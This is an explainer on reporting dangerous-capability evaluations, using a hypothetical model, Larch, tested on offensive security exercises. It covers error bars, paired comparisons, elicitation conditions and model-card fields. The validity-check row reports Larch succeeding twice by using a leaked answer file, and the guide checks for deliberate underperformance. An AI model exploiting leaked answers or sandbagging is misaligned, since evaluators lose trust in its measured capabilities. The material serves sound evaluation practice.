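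| Condition | Score | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reasoning nor tools | 12% | ±6.4 |
| Reasoning only | 21% | ±8.0 |
| Tools only | 25% | ±8.5 |
| Reasoning and tools | 46% | ±9.8 |
| The same with a better scaffold | 55% | ±9.8 |
| The same with ten times the budget | 64%, still rising | ±9.4 |

Without tools, Larch sees the program's code and must write a complete attack in one go, which the tester then runs. With tools, it has a command line and can try things out. The first four conditions use a simple loop. The token limit per exercise is 1 million in the first five conditions and 10 million in the last.

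### Why reasoning and tools add more together

Reasoning alone adds 9 points to the bare model's 12%, and tools alone add 13. If these gains added up, Larch would score 34% with both. It scores 46%, and statisticians call the extra 12 points an interaction. A plausible cause is that a failed command gives Larch a lot of useful information, but only if it can both run the command and reason about the result.

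Reasoning and tools interact, so the gain from each depends on whether the other is enabled. Reasoning adds 9 points without tools and 21 with them. Tools add 13 points without reasoning and 25 with it.

Many ablations remove one thing at a time from the full set-up. Here, removing reasoning lowers Larch's score by 21 points, and removing tools lowers it by 25. Those drops add up to 46 points, which suggests that Larch would score zero with neither, but it scores 12%. The developer has to test all four combinations of reasoning and tools to see this.

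Part of the interaction comes from measuring gains in percentage points. Gains can also be measured in odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved exercises. Reasoning alone multiplies Larch's odds by 1.95, and tools alone multiply them by 2.44. Applying both multipliers to the bare model's odds gives a predicted score of 39%, so on this scale the combination beats the prediction by 7 points instead of 12. Publishing all four scores lets readers use either scale.

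### How uncertain the scores are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for a 95% interval around a score p on n independent tasks:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 46% on 100 exercises has a standard error of 4.98 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval is 46% plus or minus 9.8 points, or about 36% to 56%. For a score of 64%, the interval is plus or minus 9.4 points, or about 55% to 73%.

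The first interval extends above 50%, so the developer couldn't have ruled out the capability with much confidence from the 46% score, even if no better scaffold existed. With 100 exercises, Larch would have to score 40% or less for the whole interval to fall below the threshold.

These intervals are slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which intervals of this kind on 100 questions contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. It recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For Larch's 46%, the Wilson interval runs from 36.6% to 55.7%, which is not importantly different. The choice of interval matters more for scores near zero. If a model solves none of 100 exercises, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval extends up to 3.7%.

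The formula also assumes that the exercises are independent. If the developer had made ten variants of each of ten programs, Larch might solve or fail whole groups together, and the true uncertainty would be larger. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The intervals in the table are for the wider set. They would be narrower if only these 100 exercises mattered, because the uncertainty would come solely from Larch doing better or worse on another attempt. A developer concerned about real software should use the wider intervals and say so.

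### Comparing conditions task by task

The better scaffold raises Larch's score from 46% to 55%. Someone who knows only the two totals has to treat them as results from separate sets of exercises. The gain is then 9 points plus or minus 13.8, which could easily be chance.

But Larch attempted the same exercises both times. A paired analysis compares the two results on each exercise, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty. Suppose the better scaffold solves 12 exercises that the simple loop failed, and fails 3 that the simple loop solved. The formula given earlier for the net gain from tools gives a standard error of 3.8 points, so the gain is 9 points plus or minus 7.4.

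With so few changed results, an exact test is safer. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses an exact version of McNemar's test when fewer than 25 results differ. If both scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the better scaffold probably does help.

If the better scaffold had solved 25 exercises that the other failed, and failed 16 that the other solved, the gain would still be 9 points, but with a margin of error of plus or minus 12.4 points. Readers therefore need the result for each exercise, as well as the totals, to work out the margin. Chandrahas had only totals when reanalysing nine models' scores on a general-knowledge exam, and had to use the weaker unpaired test. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically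 significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Averaging repeated attempts reduces the luck in a single attempt, which pairing doesn't remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the effect of both steps on a coding test with 164 questions. For typical models that score around 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to 2 to 4. If Larch's developer can do more runs, repeating the two conditions it most wants to compare would be a good use of them.

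Pairing also narrows the uncertainty in the interaction between reasoning and tools. For each exercise, the developer counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, adds the results with both and with neither, and subtracts the two results with only one. Suppose this gives +1 on 20 exercises, −1 on 8 and 0 on the rest. The interaction is then 12 points plus or minus 10, compared with plus or minus 16 when calculated from the totals alone. Reasoning and tools probably reinforce each other, but the extra gain could be from 2 to 22 points.

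Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. The developer should name the important comparisons in advance or correct for all 15.

### The short entry and the wrong conclusion

Suppose Larch's model card contains only this:

> Security exercises: 46%, below threshold.

The score is accurate, but because it is below 50%, most readers would wrongly conclude that Larch lacks the capability and needs no extra protection. Larch scores 64% with a better scaffold and a larger budget, and the whole interval around that score is above the threshold.

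The omission could be innocent if another team was still working on the scaffold when the developer wrote the card. The advance declaration didn't prevent the omission because it set a threshold without specifying the condition.

A better declaration would be "We will rule out the capability only if the whole 95% interval is below 50% in the strongest condition we can run for $20 per exercise, and the score has stopped rising." McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Registration makes it harder to choose a convenient condition afterwards.

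With a score of 64%, this test can't support the rule-out claim, so the developer has to investigate further or add protection.

### The full entry

Most of the fields below come from two standards, one by McCaslin and colleagues and one by OpenAI. Internet access has its own row here because neither standard lists it as a separate field.

| Field | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|
| Claim | Capability under strong elicitation. Larch solved 64 of 100 exercises (95% interval 55% to 73%), so we do not rule out the capability of concern. We registered the 50% threshold with an outside evaluator before testing. |
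| Model version | The release model with extra training to reduce refusals. On 50 harmless programming tasks, this version solved 41 and the release model 42. |
| Safeguards | All filters were off. Larch refused one exercise, which we counted as a failure. |
| Reasoning effort | "High". In a pilot on 30 development exercises, Larch solved 17 at "high" and 16 at "max". |
| Tools | Command line, Python, debugger and network scanner, with versions listed in the appendix. The logs show that all of them worked. |
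| Internet access | None. Larch had stored copies of manuals and software packages. An attacker with live access might do better. |
| Scaffold | Our own, version 2.3. It summarises old text and lets Larch search earlier messages. We tried 11 versions over three weeks, using only the development exercises. |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per exercise, with no time limit. The average cost was $16 per exercise, or $25 per success. The score was 61% at 5 million tokens and still rising at 10 million. |
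| Attempts | One per exercise in each condition. We did not test how many more exercises Larch would solve with further attempts. |
| Ablations | Scores for all six conditions, with a file giving the result of every exercise in each. |
| Validity checks | We read every transcript. In the strongest condition, Larch first solved 66 exercises, but two of these successes used an answer file left in the exercise by mistake. We removed the file and reran both, and Larch failed them. Of the 36 final failures, 21 ended at the token limit. We found no sign of deliberate underperformance. |
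| Withheld details | Prompts that describe attack techniques. An outside evaluator, named in the appendix and paid by us, spent five days with the prompts and transcripts and reran 20 exercises. Its attached statement reports that it found no easy way to raise the score. |

Readers can use the budget row to estimate how a higher token limit might change the score. Doubling the limit from 5 to 10 million added 3 points, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase. If that rate held, Larch would score roughly 74% at 100 million tokens. This is only a projection, but it is consistent with the 21 failures that ended at the token limit.

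The average of $25 per success doesn't show how the cost grows. If the whole test cost $220 at the smaller budget and $1,600 at the larger one, the nine additional successes cost about $153 each. That is still cheap for a criminal gang, so the assessment should include the larger budget.

McCaslin and colleagues let developers describe a standard set-up once and then list only the differences for each test, so a developer with twenty tests doesn't have to write twenty tables like this one. This works only if the developer lists every difference. A phrase such as "standard set-up with minor changes" would leave readers guessing what had changed.

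Their standard also includes a forecast of how better elicitation might improve the model's performance over the next three to six months. A developer that publishes the weights should add a forecast for the next 12 to 24 months. Larch's developer should include a forecast, since its own results suggest the score will go up.

### A minimum version

A developer short of time could publish a single paragraph:

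> Larch solved 64 of 100 security exercises (95% interval 55% to 73%), with one attempt each, high reasoning effort, a command line and hacking tools, no internet access, and 10 million tokens per exercise. We used our own scaffold, which summarises old text, and a version of the model with reduced refusals and no filters. It solved 55 with a tenth of the tokens, and 46 with that smaller budget in a simple loop. The score was still rising as the token budget grew, so it is a lower bound. We had declared that a score below 50% would rule out the capability, and we do not rule it out. We read every transcript and removed two successes that used a leaked answer.

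The paragraph leaves out the cost, the scaffold's development and the outside review, but a reader can still tell what the score means.

A developer may not have time for all the runs. If Larch's developer had completed only the first four conditions, it could honestly write: "Larch solved 46 of 100 exercises in a simple loop with 1 million tokens each. We have not tried a better scaffold or a larger budget, so this result does not rule out the capability."

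### Which fields matter for which claim

For a rule-out claim, the most important fields are the scaffold, budget, number of attempts and safeguards, because a weak choice in any of them can push the score below the threshold. The ablations show how much the score changes when the developer improves the set-up. In Larch's case, two improvements added 18 points, so even a score of 35% from the simple loop would not have been reassuring.

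For a comparison, matching conditions matter more than the strongest possible ones. Suppose another developer's model, Rowan, solves 52 of the same exercises in the simple loop with reasoning, the same tools and 1 million tokens. The right figure for Larch is then 46%, its result under those conditions, rather than the 64% at the top of its card. Based on the totals, Rowan is ahead by 6 points, plus or minus 13.8, which is too uncertain to name a winner. The file of results for each exercise is the most useful field here because it allows a paired comparison. Readers also need to know that both developers used the same version of the exercises and the same scoring rules.

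The validity checks matter for both claims. Spurious failures undermine a rule-out claim more than false successes do. In a comparison, either error can change the ranking if it affects one model more than the other.

### What the full entry cannot prove

Even the full entry can't show that Larch has reached its limit. If Larch's score had levelled off at 30% in all six conditions, a seventh might still have raised it above 50%.

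Readers also can't see runs that the developer left out. The outside evaluator could check the transcripts it received, and its 20 reruns are good evidence that the set-up works as described, but it couldn't rule out that someone had obtained a higher score and deleted it.

The exercises may be a poor guide to real attacks. Each one contains an exploitable flaw, and nobody is defending the system. A company's network may have no such flaw, or may have staff who notice the intrusion, so 64% could overstate Larch's chances there. It could also understate them, because a real attacker could use the internet and keep trying for months. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty from testing Larch once on a limited number of similar exercises, not these differences.
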